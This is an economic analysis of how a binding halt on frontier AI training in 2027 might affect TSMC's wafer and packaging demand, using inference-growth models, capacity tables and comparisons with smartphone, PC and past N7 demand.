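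A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read the model's active parameters from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so if those parameters take up 70 gigabytes, it can write at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user, however many multiplying circuits it has. With memory as slow as a phone's, at 100 gigabytes a second, it would write fewer than two.

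Serving many users together is more efficient because each read of the model's parameters can produce a token for every user. Training has this advantage without needing many users, because the model can process thousands of known tokens at once. So an accelerator without HBM would be a poor choice for either job, though for different reasons.

Amazon once sold separate chips for the two jobs, which makes a useful comparison. Its first Trainium was for training and its Inferentia2 was for inference. Both date from 2022–23, so they are small by current standards. Amazon's published specifications are nearly identical:

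| | Trainium (first generation) | Inferentia2 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 2, of the same design | 2, of the same design |
| 16-bit calculations per second | 190 trillion | 190 trillion |
| HBM | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory speed | 820 GB a second | 820 GB a second |
| Chips in the largest server | 16, linked in a grid | 12, linked in a ring |

Trainium differs from Inferentia2 mainly in having more links to neighbouring chips, which suits it to training. A customer who switched an order from Trainium to Inferentia2 would have saved on networking, but would have needed about as much processor silicon and the same kind of packaging for each chip.

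Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 GPUs in one rack. On the company's August 2025 earnings call, CFO Colette Kress said that OpenAI, Meta and Mistral were using it both to train their next models and to serve existing ones. Fast links between GPUs help with inference as well as training because large models no longer fit on one accelerator.

Not all inference chips need CoWoS, however. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, is for the stage of inference that processes a long prompt before the answer begins. This stage handles many tokens at once and depends less on memory speed, so Nvidia chose ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. If such designs became common, inference demand could fill TSMC's wafer factories and still leave some packaging lines idle.

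The claim that TSMC built CoWoS for training is therefore partly true of 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor basis for predicting 2027. A halt would leave packaging lines idle only if total demand for accelerators with HBM fell below packaging capacity.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The three estimates are for the share of new accelerators in 2027 that would go to frontier R&D if there were no halt.

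| Estimate | Laboratories' share of new accelerators | R&D fraction | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 65% | 70% | about 45% |

The low estimate assumes that the labs grow no faster than everyone else and that half of their computing goes to serving customers. These assumptions would fit a year when agents spread quickly through ordinary businesses and cloud companies kept many of the new chips for other customers. The R&D fraction is close to Anthropic's lower limit for the first half of 2026 and to OpenAI's share when Microsoft's inference is included.

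In the middle estimate, the laboratories grow 2.5-fold, somewhat faster than the rest of the market, and the R&D fraction stays where it has been at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that in 2025, but they began the year with small fleets, while Google and Meta already had large ones. The shortage at TSMC also makes it difficult for all five laboratories to quadruple at once.

The high estimate requires the laboratories to nearly quadruple their capacity and use 70% of that capacity for R&D, while others double theirs. OpenAI used about that share for R&D in 2024. Heavier use of reinforcement learning, or of AI agents to run experiments, could bring laboratories back to that share even as their sales grow.

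The R&D fraction comes from only two laboratories, and applying it to Google, Meta and SpaceXAI is a guess. Google also runs search and video, and its AI laboratory may serve far more free users relative to its experiments than Anthropic does, which would lower the estimate. Including frontier-scale training outside the five laboratories, which the calculation omits, would raise the share. A halt with a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP would also raise it by covering many smaller developers.

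H100 equivalents measure how many calculations chips can do, not how much silicon TSMC sells. Amazon's Trainium2 does about two-thirds as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100, so a laboratory that relies on such chips may need more wafers than its computing capacity suggests. This could change the result by a few percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between the low and high estimates.

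A training-only halt might remove less than the full 20–45%. Final training runs took 7% of OpenAI's computing in 2024. If that share held across laboratories, and they used half of new accelerators, stopping only final runs while experiments continued would directly remove 3.5% of demand for new accelerators. The loss could also exceed the training share if customers lost interest in models that stopped improving. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

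## Could inference absorb the chips that training no longer needs?

Other buyers are already waiting for TSMC's capacity, so TSMC might lose no revenue from the first orders that laboratories cancelled. But a halt would free accelerators already installed in data centres, and inference could expand on those for some months before it needed new ones. If inference kept doubling every year, a training-only halt would reduce demand for new accelerators by roughly a quarter to a half in its first year. If inference growth slowed to 50% a year, demand would fall by 70% or more.

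### How long is the queue?

Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC would need a long time to meet customer demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). On TSMC's July call, he described the gap between demand and supply as "very big" and said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

On its October call, a month after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower AI development, TSMC said it had seen no sign of weakening demand, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Even after allowing for the cloud companies' finances and power supply, it found that demand exceeded what it could make, and it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

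The queue would help TSMC less if the waiting buyers had no electricity for their chips. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, management said in January that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck. If that is still true, many of the waiting buyers could use extra accelerators soon after receiving them.

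The queue also has to outlast TSMC's expansion. TSMC expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, and new N3 factories in Tainan and Arizona should start production that year, according to the transcript in 张. Another Tainan factory and one in Japan are due to follow in 2028. So, as with packaging, a later halt would leave TSMC with more capacity to fill.

A halt would remove both the training orders TSMC is already filling and those that laboratories still have in the queue. Suppose customers want 130 accelerators for every 100 that TSMC can make, and 30% of all orders, the middle estimate for 2027, are for frontier training. Without the training orders, customers would want 91, and 9% of capacity would have no buyer. If customers wanted 150 before the halt, they would still want 105 after it, and TSMC would stay full.

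This calculation assumes that the remaining customers want as many new chips as before. They might not, because they could also use the laboratories' training chips.

### How fast is inference growing?

Nobody publishes a figure for the worldwide growth of inference computing, but laboratories' revenue is one clue. OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. At that rate, it would nearly double in a year. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, over twice its first-quarter revenue.

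AI companies' cost of serving customers is a better guide to chip demand than their revenue is. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its cost of serving customers, which rose about 2.3-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. OpenAI's cost rose about 2.8-fold in 2025. These increases understate the growth in computing if each unit of computing got cheaper.

Token counts overstate the growth in chip demand even more than revenue does. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. It did not need 50 times as many chips, because smaller models and better software reduce the computation needed per token. Each newer chip can also do more computation, as TSMC said on its October 2025 call, according to VectorShift's summary.

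OpenAI and Anthropic are among the fastest-growing users of AI chips, so worldwide inference is probably growing more slowly than their serving costs, which rose 2.3-fold and 2.8-fold. A doubling each year is a reasonable central assumption, with 1.5-fold and 3-fold growth as alternatives.

Bernstein analysts said in September that inference was driving more of the demand for AI chips and that supply was short, as Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reported. They also pointed out that a slowdown is not a pause. Both points are fair responses to Amodei's proposal, though estimates of inference demand probably include some inference used for training.

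### What agents need besides accelerators

An agent asked to fix a software bug calls a model, edits a file, runs tests, reads the results and calls the model again. The model runs on accelerators, while the edits and tests run on ordinary server CPUs. As companies use more agents, they need more accelerators and more CPUs.

TSMC said in October that demand for CPUs for AI agents was growing and still far exceeded supply, according to Eastmoney's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026). TSMC is well placed to serve that demand whichever designer wins. Wei said in July that almost all companies designing server CPUs, whether x86, Arm or RISC-V, were TSMC customers.

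Server CPUs use the same leading-edge nodes as accelerators, so TSMC could offer the wafers from a cancelled accelerator order to a CPU designer without building new capacity. The CPU would need a finished design for that node, because moving a design from N2 to N3, for example, means redoing much of the work. The AMD forecast reported by Yang suggests that CPUs could also take some of the packaging capacity.

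The size of TSMC's accelerator revenue limits how much of it CPUs could replace. If accelerators bring in a quarter to a third of TSMC's revenue in 2026, each 10% of accelerator orders is worth roughly US$5 billion a year. To replace the first 10%, TSMC's other HPC chips would have to bring in extra revenue equal to about a tenth of the roughly US$49 billion they earned in 2025. This seems achievable while CPU designers are short of wafers. Replacing half of the accelerator orders would take about US$25 billion, on top of the growth TSMC already expects from CPUs and networking chips.

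A halt would also remove some CPU demand, because the software for agents' practice tasks in reinforcement learning runs on CPUs too. Networking chips are more exposed, because the clusters freed by a halt would already have networks fast enough for training.

### How long would the freed chips last?

The time that inference needs to fill the freed chips depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the fraction of installed computing used for frontier training, and let *g* be the factor by which inference grows in a year. Count the whole installed fleet as 1. When the halt starts, inference uses 1 − *s* of it. After *t* years, inference needs (1 − *s*) × *g*^*t*. The fleet is full again after *T* years, when that amount reaches 1:

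(1 − *s*) × *g*^*T* = 1

Taking logarithms gives:

*T* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

If training uses half of the fleet and inference doubles every year, *T* is one year. During that year, inference needs no new chips. The table gives *T* for other values.

| Fraction used for training (*s*) | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 months | 3.9 months | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 10.6 months | 6.2 months | 3.9 months |
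| 40% | 15.1 months | 8.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 50% | 20.5 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |

Half is probably too high for the world as a whole. If the five big laboratories have 40% of installed computing and use 60% of that for R&D, *s* is 24%, and *T* is just under five months when inference doubles every year. (This *s* is lower than the 30% used for new accelerators because the laboratories' fleets are growing faster than other companies'.)

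The five-month gap in purchases would begin only when customers took fewer deliveries to let inference catch up. Accelerators already in production would keep arriving for some time after the halt, and the idle fraction would stay at 24% as long as the fleet grew as fast as inference.

A gap of a few months would cause a large fall in that year's orders. Suppose the fleet would have doubled from 1 to 2 without a halt, so that customers would have bought 1 unit of computing. With a halt, inference needs 0.76 × 2 = 1.52 by the end of the year. The fleet already provides 1, so customers buy only 0.52, or 48% less. As a general formula, which holds as long as customers still buy something:

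first-year fall in purchases = *s* × *g* / (*g* − 1)

With *g* = 2, the fall is twice the training share. In the second year, purchases are only *s*, or 24%, lower than they would have been, because the surplus has gone. Economists call this the accelerator principle, where a modest change in how much equipment an industry needs causes a much larger change in how much it buys.

Unmet demand for chips would reduce the fall in purchases. If the fleet doubled over the past year, a year's production equals half of today's fleet. Unmet demand worth 30% of that production, the low end of what analysts assumed in July for 3 nm and newer chips, equals 15% of the fleet. If 70% of that demand is for uses other than frontier training, those uses could immediately absorb freed capacity equal to about 10% of the fleet. *T* would then fall from almost five months to two and a half, and first-year purchases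 would fall by 27% instead of 48%. This assumes that a full year's unmet demand is still waiting and that none of it is exaggerated.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The formula treats all chips as interchangeable. This is nearly right technically, but ownership is an obstacle. A laboratory that uses 60% of its computing for R&D would need about 16 months to fill its own chips with inference if its inference doubled every year, and it would have many spare chips until then. A cloud company can easily give rented chips to another customer when a contract ends, but a laboratory with several years left on its lease would have to sublet its spare chips, perhaps to a competitor, or leave them partly idle.

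The formula also assumes that all the freed computing goes to inference, but when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

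Safety work can use a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it monitors in training and evaluation, according to 刘. If safety research and monitoring took a quarter of the computing freed by a halt, *T* would fall from just under five months to 3.7 months. A laboratory that expected to resume training soon might also keep chips in reserve. Those chips would not serve customers, so they would not reduce demand for new ones.

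Replacing old chips has little effect on *T* when the fleet has been growing fast. If accelerators last four years and output has doubled every year, about 7% of the fleet will be due for replacement in the next year. Replacing those chips on time would shorten *T* by about two weeks.

The assumption that inference growth stays unchanged matters most. The next table shows different rates of inference growth in the year after a halt, with the training share kept at 24%. As before, the assumption is that the fleet would have doubled without the halt.

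| Growth of inference after the halt | Fall in accelerator purchases, no queue | Fall in accelerator purchases, with the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 100% | 88% |
| 1.5-fold | 86% | 70% |
| 2-fold | 48% | 27% |
| 2.5-fold | 10% | none |

Inference would have to grow about 2.6-fold in the year to absorb all the chips that training no longer needs, or 2.3-fold with help from the queue. Chip purchases are very sensitive to inference growth. TSMC's customers would lose more orders if that growth slowed from 2-fold to 1.5-fold than they would from the loss of training.

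### Would cloud companies keep building?

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said that if AI progress slowed, cloud companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon spent less and kept using the warehouses it had, so its cash flow rose.

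The stock market moved roughly in line with Luria's argument. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Nvidia fell more than 3% and AMD between 5% and 6% in morning trading, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $500 billion in market value worldwide that day, according to *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (樊, 2026). These moves are weak evidence about a real halt, because oil prices and interest rates were rising at the same time, Amazon's shares fell despite its large cloud business, and Luria himself doubted that the laboratories were slowing down.

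Other analysts thought spending would hold up. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing. Deutsche Bank, quoted by 樊, found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals kept investing. These are good arguments against a large effect from a voluntary slowdown by two laboratories, but they don't apply to a halt that binds every developer, because nobody would be allowed to catch up by training. Market watchers quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) expected little long-term effect because demand exceeded supply. This also leaves open how a binding halt would affect demand.

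A strategist at Tiger Brokers told 樊 that the next phase of AI demand may depend less on how often developers train new models than on how heavily people use them. That argument would still apply under a binding halt. Most companies adopt a technology well after it becomes available, so the models of 2026 could keep spreading for years. Wei said in October that open models, which anyone can download and run, were lowering the barrier to using AI and increasing demand for advanced chips. A training-only halt would leave existing open models in use.

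But some of today's growth comes from models becoming able to do new jobs. Better models turned chatbots into agents, and agents use far more computing per task. If models stopped improving, companies could still use agents for more of the tasks they already handle, but not for jobs they can't yet do reliably. Demand wouldn't necessarily collapse without new models. Anthropic relies on its newest models for revenue, but customers may switch to whichever model is best and would keep paying for it if nothing better appeared.

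With *s* at 24%, a halt would immediately give inference about 32% more computing (1 ÷ 0.76). The fall in rental prices needed to find users for it would depend on how strongly demand responds to price. If a 1% price cut raises use by about 1%, prices would fall by 24%. If it raises use by 2%, they would fall by only 13%, and if by 0.5%, by 42%. No good measurement of this response exists for AI computing, but the premium that Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter suggests that buyers were short of it. Even if all the freed chips were used, lower rental prices would make new data centres less profitable, and their owners might postpone them.

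Cloud companies might also keep their chips longer. They now replace accelerators partly because new models need more memory and faster links, and they would have less reason to do so if models stopped growing. They would still have some reason to upgrade, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. How long companies keep chips has little effect on total purchases while the fleet is doubling, but would have a large effect if growth stopped. In a fleet of constant size, keeping chips for six years instead of four cuts annual purchases by a third.

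Usage would probably hold up better in the first year of a halt than later, because companies would still be adopting models they already had. But orders could fall sooner than usage. Cloud companies order chips for the demand they expect a year or more ahead, so a halt that looked permanent could reduce orders while their data centres were still full. Charu Chanana of Saxo, also quoted by 樊, said that investors had priced in continued rapid improvement in models as well as strong demand. If investors stopped expecting this, developers and smaller cloud companies that depend on outside money would find it harder to pay for new chips.

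A construction slowdown would also affect some of TSMC's older factories. Wei said in July that power-management chips, which TSMC makes on much older nodes, were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them.

### What if chip sales are restricted too?

If a halt came with chip limits, the queue for accelerators would no longer protect TSMC, which could sell only what the rules allowed even if buyers wanted every chip the laboratories gave up. If the rules allowed little more than replacing existing chips, as in the MIRI draft, sales could fall to a small fraction of their previous level however fast inference grew.

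In a training-only halt, inference can grow for roughly *T* before customers need new chips. With chip limits, inference would run short at that point instead. If training used 24% of the fleet, inference could grow by 32% in total, which would take just under five months at the current assumed rate. After that, growth would have to come from more efficient software, chips held in reserve or whatever expansion the rules permitted. Rental prices would probably rise, but that would benefit the owners of existing chips, not TSMC.

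TSMC could still sell server CPUs if the rules covered only AI chips. Demand for CPUs would be strong at first, as agents moved onto the freed accelerators. It would weaken once those accelerators were fully used, because agents need accelerators to run their models. Some developers might run smaller models on CPUs, and governments would then have to decide whether a CPU designed for that work counted as an AI chip.

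Before the limits took effect, customers who expected them would have good reason to order as many accelerators as they could. TSMC's queue might therefore be longest just before the limits made it useless.

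## Could smartphones and PCs refill the leading-edge factories?

If a halt reduced accelerator orders, TSMC could offer the unused wafers to designers of phone and PC chips, some of whom already want more wafers than they can get. But a phone needs very little silicon compared with an accelerator, and phone and PC sales are falling. In the first year, these customers could probably take between a tenth and just over a third of the wafers that a training-only halt freed.

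### Which phones and PCs use N3 and N2?

Apple introduced its first N2 chip, the M6, in a new Mac mini in August 2026, according to Chen's *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone* (2026). The A20 Pro followed in September. Apple uses it in the iPhone 18 Pro (from US$1,199), the iPhone 18 Pro Max (from US$1,299) and the folding iPhone Duo (from US$1,999), according to 鉅亨網's *蘋果A20 Pro首發台積電2奈米 封裝與散熱成關鍵* (2026). Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design the chips in most expensive Android phones, chose an improved version of N2 called N2P for their 2026 flagship chips, according to leaks reported in 快科技's *高通联发科首发台积电第二代2nm工艺* (2026).

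N3 is the node used for the previous few generations of phone chips. Apple first used it in a phone in 2023, and Qualcomm and MediaTek adopted it later. TSMC also makes AMD's PC processors, and Intel, which has its own factories, buys N3 wafers for parts of some of its PC processors.

These customers are short of wafers too. Liu (2026) reported in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* that phone-chip designers moved their flagships to N2 in 2026 mainly to avoid N3, the most heavily booked node. N2 then became scarce as well. By September, the shortage looked likely to keep designers splitting their chip models between nodes through 2027, Liu (2026) reported in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*.

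Some phone customers are waiting for capacity, but many of them want N2, and Nvidia's recent accelerators use N3 and the N5 family. A halt in 2027 would therefore free a lot of capacity on nodes that makers of the most expensive phones are leaving.

### Which factories can switch?

TSMC can make N3 phone chips on the same machines it uses for N3 accelerators by loading different reticles and adjusting the process. If a phone chip is already in production, TSMC only has to start more wafers, which are finished three to four months later.

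A new chip takes much longer. Wei said on TSMC's January 2026 call that customers need two to three years to design a product for an advanced node, and another one to two years to increase production. A phone company that began a new N3 design in response to a halt in January 2027 would probably not need many wafers for it before 2030. Until then, TSMC could increase sales only of chips that customers had already designed or started designing.

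Moving capacity between nodes is harder than changing products. TSMC usually builds a new factory for each new node and keeps the old one running, as Culpium explains. But the AI boom has led it to convert N5 equipment to N3 and to share work among N7, N5 and N3, so that machines on one node can do some steps for another. N5 and N3 use the same basic type of transistor, so much of the equipment suits both. N2 uses a different type, called a nanosheet, and TSMC does not list it among the nodes that share capacity.

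This sharing is useful in a shortage because TSMC can move work from its busiest machines to idle ones. It would help much less in a halt, when orders for N5 and N3 accelerators would fall together. Older nodes could not use much of the equipment either. In July Wei said demand for those nodes was "not that strong" outside specific areas such as power-management chips and image sensors, according to TSMC's transcript. TSMC could at least stop converting N5 equipment to N3, which would keep the N3 surplus from growing.

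### How much new capacity is coming?

TSMC would have to find buyers for the output of its new factories as well as for the wafers that accelerator customers gave up. The dates below come from the October call transcript in 张.

| New capacity | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| N3, Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| N3, second Arizona factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| N3, another factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
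| N3, second factory in Japan | 2028 |
| N2 family, several sites | Already running; annual capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| A14, the node after N2 | 2028 |

TSMC has not said how many wafers the new factories will process. For a rough sense of scale, one N2 plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month by July 2026, according to the headline of *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026).

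A14 matters because phone designers move to newer nodes. Wei said in July that smartphone and HPC customers were both showing strong interest in it. If flagship phones start moving to A14 from 2028, N3 will be two nodes behind, and TSMC will have to fill four new N3 factories with accelerators, server CPUs, PCs and cheaper phones.

### How many phones would fill 10,000 wafers a month?

The usual estimate of how many chips fit on a round wafer subtracts the partial chips at the edge. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a chip of area *A*:

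chips per wafer = π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

With *d* = 300 mm and *A* = 100 mm², about the size of a phone's main processor, this gives 707 − 67 = 640 chips per wafer. If 83% of them work, each wafer yields about 530 usable chips. At 10,000 wafers a month, half the July output of that N2 plant, TSMC would get about 64 million phone processors a year.

The next table repeats the calculation for other products. The PC row assumes the same defect density as the phone row, but the yield falls to about 76% because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. The accelerator row assumes that 50 of the 64 processors on a wafer are usable, since designers can sell a large chip with a faulty part switched off.

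| Product | Leading-edge silicon in each | Products per wafer | Products a year from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 100 mm² | 530 | 64 million |
| PC | 150 mm² | 315 | 38 million |
| Accelerator | two processors of 800 mm² | 25 | 3 million |

One accelerator uses as much of a wafer as 21 phone chips. If customers cancelled a million accelerators, TSMC would need orders for 21 million more phone chips to keep the same machines busy.

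Those orders would be large compared with the phone market. The market research firm IDC expects Apple to ship 247 million iPhones in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). At 100 square millimetres each, their processors would take about 39,000 wafers a month. Processors for all the phones sold worldwide that year would take 150,000 wafers a month, and those for all PCs would take 60,000, but most phones and many PCs use older nodes or chips from other factories.

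TSMC doesn't publish the number of wafers it uses for accelerators. Two rough methods give quite different answers for 2026:

- **From packaging:** if TSMC processes 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in the year, with 12–21 packages on each and two large processors in each package, it needs 48,000–84,000 processor wafers a month.
- **From revenue:** accelerators probably bring in US$44–59 billion, a quarter to a third of the total. Subtracting US$21 billion for packaging leaves US$23–38 billion, enough to pay for 96,000–158,000 wafers a month at an assumed price of US$20,000 each.

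The packaging method leaves out the smaller chips in each package and any processors that other companies package. The revenue method depends heavily on the assumed price. A round figure of 100,000 wafers a month is a reasonable compromise.

If inference kept doubling every year, a training-only halt would reduce first-year accelerator purchases by 27% if queued demand offset part of the drop, or 48% otherwise. At 2026 volumes, that would free 27,000–48,000 wafers a month, enough for 172–305 million phones a year. For iPhones alone to use even 27,000 extra wafers a month, Apple would have to sell 70% more of them.

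### How weak is the market?

Phone and PC companies are going through an exceptionally bad period, mainly because of AI. Gangwar reports that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, so phone and PC makers pay much more for the rest. IDC's December forecast is below. The 2028 growth rates come from TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

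| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) | +3.1% |
| PCs | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) | +4.0% |

Even after the small rebound in 2028, phone shipments would be about 22% below their 2025 level. Counterpoint Research, another firm that tracks the market, expects a fall of only 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Counterpoint's forecast for 2028 would still leave shipments 14% below 2025, as calculated in GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

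Forecasters have repeatedly been too optimistic about this slump. In February 2026, IDC still expected phone shipments to grow 2% in 2027 (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026). It later cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones between August and December alone.

TSMC has been much less worried about higher memory prices. When an analyst asked in January how they would affect demand, Wei answered, "For TSMC, no impact." He said that TSMC supplies chips for most high-end smartphones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices, and that the phone makers had given it healthy forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

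The evidence since then mostly supports him. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. In May IDC (2026) described Apple and Samsung as resilient in the premium market, and forecast a decline of just 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than US$800. TSMC's own smartphone revenue was flat in the third quarter, while world shipments fell 22% to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). (Chips for new N2 phones probably helped, because a newer node costs more per wafer.)

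Wei has become more cautious about the rest of the market. In July he said price-sensitive products were "being challenged" by rising component prices, and in October he said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 for the same reason.

But steady demand for premium phones wouldn't refill the factories, because TSMC already makes the chips for those phones. After a halt, it would need customers to order more than they do now. iPhone sales have fallen only 2.8%, and reversing that whole decline would add about 7 million iPhones, which would need only 1,100 wafers a month.

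### Would cheaper memory revive demand?

A halt could help phone and PC makers by reducing AI companies' demand for memory. Accelerator designers would order less HBM, and memory companies would use the freed capacity to make ordinary memory for other devices. The effect could be large, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

If AI uses half of the world's memory capacity, a 27% fall in AI's use would raise the supply for phones, PCs and other products by up to 27%. If phone makers got their full share and memory were the only thing limiting sales, phone shipments in 2027 could be about 1.21 billion instead of 953 million, which is close to the 1.27 billion shipped in 2025.

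Cheaper memory would mainly bring back low-end phones, whose chips don't use N3 or N2. IDC expects shipments of phones costing less than US$200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of some 353 million is larger than the fall in the whole market. IDC expects shipments of phones above US$200 to rise slightly, from about 734 million to 773 million, partly because price increases push some models over that threshold. If the low-end phones returned, TSMC might sell more wafers on N7 and older nodes, but these would not fill the factories that had made accelerators.

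PCs offer more room for recovery. Shipments in 2027 would be about 69 million below 2025, and making that many PCs would take 18,000 wafers a month if each contained 150 square millimetres of TSMC's leading-edge silicon. The real number is much smaller because Intel makes many PC processors in its own factories. AMD, whose processors TSMC makes, ships a little over 30% of x86 PC processors, according to a TechSpot headline.

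Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC's analysts also think PC sales wouldn't rebound even if AI cooled off. One reason may be that prices could stay high after the shortage. IDC research manager Jitesh Ubrani, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*, expected some easing from 2028 but not a return to 2025 prices.

The effect would also be slow. If a halt began on 1 January 2027, a plausible sequence would be:

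1. **First half of 2027:** accelerator designers reduce new HBM orders, but memory companies still deliver under existing contracts.
2. **Second half of 2027:** memory companies switch capacity to ordinary memory, which takes months to manufacture, and contract prices start to fall.
3. **Early 2028:** phone and PC makers lower prices or plan more models.
4. **Mid-2028:** TSMC delivers the additional processors for those models.

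That adds up to around a year and a half. Prices could fall sooner if memory buyers expected a glut, since they would stop paying a premium to secure supplies. But consumers might also expect cheaper devices and put off buying, which would reduce phone and PC sales at first.

IDC already expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when new memory factories open, so a halt would bring the recovery forward by perhaps six to twelve months and make it stronger. A halt might help most in 2028, because memory companies plan to offer much of the new capacity to AI and server customers first.

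A halt with chip limits would free far more memory, but also far more wafers. If accelerator production fell by 90%, other products could get up to 90% more memory. At 2026 volumes, TSMC would need new orders for 90,000 wafers a month, enough for more than 570 million phones a year. No plausible recovery in premium phones would use close to that many wafers.

### How much could these customers take in the first year?

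Most of the first-year demand would have to come from customers who want wafers now and can't get them. If about 100 million expensive Android phones a year use N3 or N2, in addition to 247 million iPhones, together they need about 55,000 wafers a month. If unmet demand is a tenth of that, it would use another 5,500 wafers a month.

Phone makers could also put last year's N3 flagship processor into a cheaper phone that would otherwise have an N5 chip. They could do this quickly because the processor already exists. But each such phone would use part of an N3 wafer instead of part of an N5 wafer, so TSMC would mainly gain the difference in price. The same applies when a designer moves a phone processor from N3 to N2.

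Phones and PCs together might take an extra 5,000–10,000 wafers a month in the first year, including up to a few thousand for PCs. This would be 10–37% of the 27,000–48,000 wafers a month that a training-only halt would free. The estimate is a guess, because neither TSMC nor its customers disclose how many wafers phone-chip designers are waiting for. Demand for server CPUs would add to this total.

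### What happened to N7 in 2022 and 2023?

TSMC has had to fill underused factories before. In October 2022 it warned that its N7 factories, which also make a variant called N6, would be less busy than in the previous three years because phone and PC sales had weakened after the pandemic and some customers had delayed products. TSMC called the problem cyclical and expected demand to pick up in the second half of 2023.

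That recovery did not happen on time. N7 brought in 23% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2023, but only 16% in the third and 17% in the fourth. The table shows estimates of how N7 revenue changed, based on TSMC's reported annual shares and total revenue, assuming that wafers made up a constant share of the total.

| Year | N7 share of wafer revenue | Estimated N7 revenue (2022 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
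| 2022 | 27% | 100 |
| 2023 | 19% | 64 |
| 2024 | 17% | 75 |
| 2025 | 14% | 83 |

N7 revenue fell by about 36% in a year. It regained 29% of that loss by 2024 and 53% by 2025, so after three years it was still below its level before the slump, even though the chip industry was booming by then. These figures slightly overstate the recovery because packaging grew faster than wafers.

The comparison isn't exact. Some customers left N7 for N5, so TSMC kept their business, while a halt would remove accelerator orders altogether. But N7 was ageing by 2022, and N3 is newer and can be used by a larger range of customers, so it should be easier to refill in 2027.

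In other ways TSMC was luckier in 2023 than it would be after a halt. Demand for AI chips was about to fill its newer nodes, and it could use some N7 equipment to support those nodes. It had also planned an N7 factory in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, but postponed it and later used the site for N2. After a halt, TSMC could similarly delay equipment for an unfinished N3 factory, but it would have no similar boom in demand to put already installed equipment to use.

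The first-year recovery of 29% falls within the 10–37% estimated for phones and PCs. The N7 episode is a good reason to doubt that TSMC could refill most of the lost wafers within a year, although it can't confirm the estimate.

### Would the refilled wafers earn as much?

Even if a phone-chip designer took over an accelerator's wafers at the same price, TSMC would lose revenue, because phone chips would leave the CoWoS packaging lines idle. Suppose accelerators bring in US$46 billion in 2026, including US$14 billion from packaging, or two-thirds of TSMC's packaging revenue. Packaging then makes up about 30% of accelerator revenue. Reselling all the wafers would therefore replace only about 70% of the lost revenue, and reselling 10–37% of them would replace 7–26%. Apple's phone chips would add a little packaging revenue.

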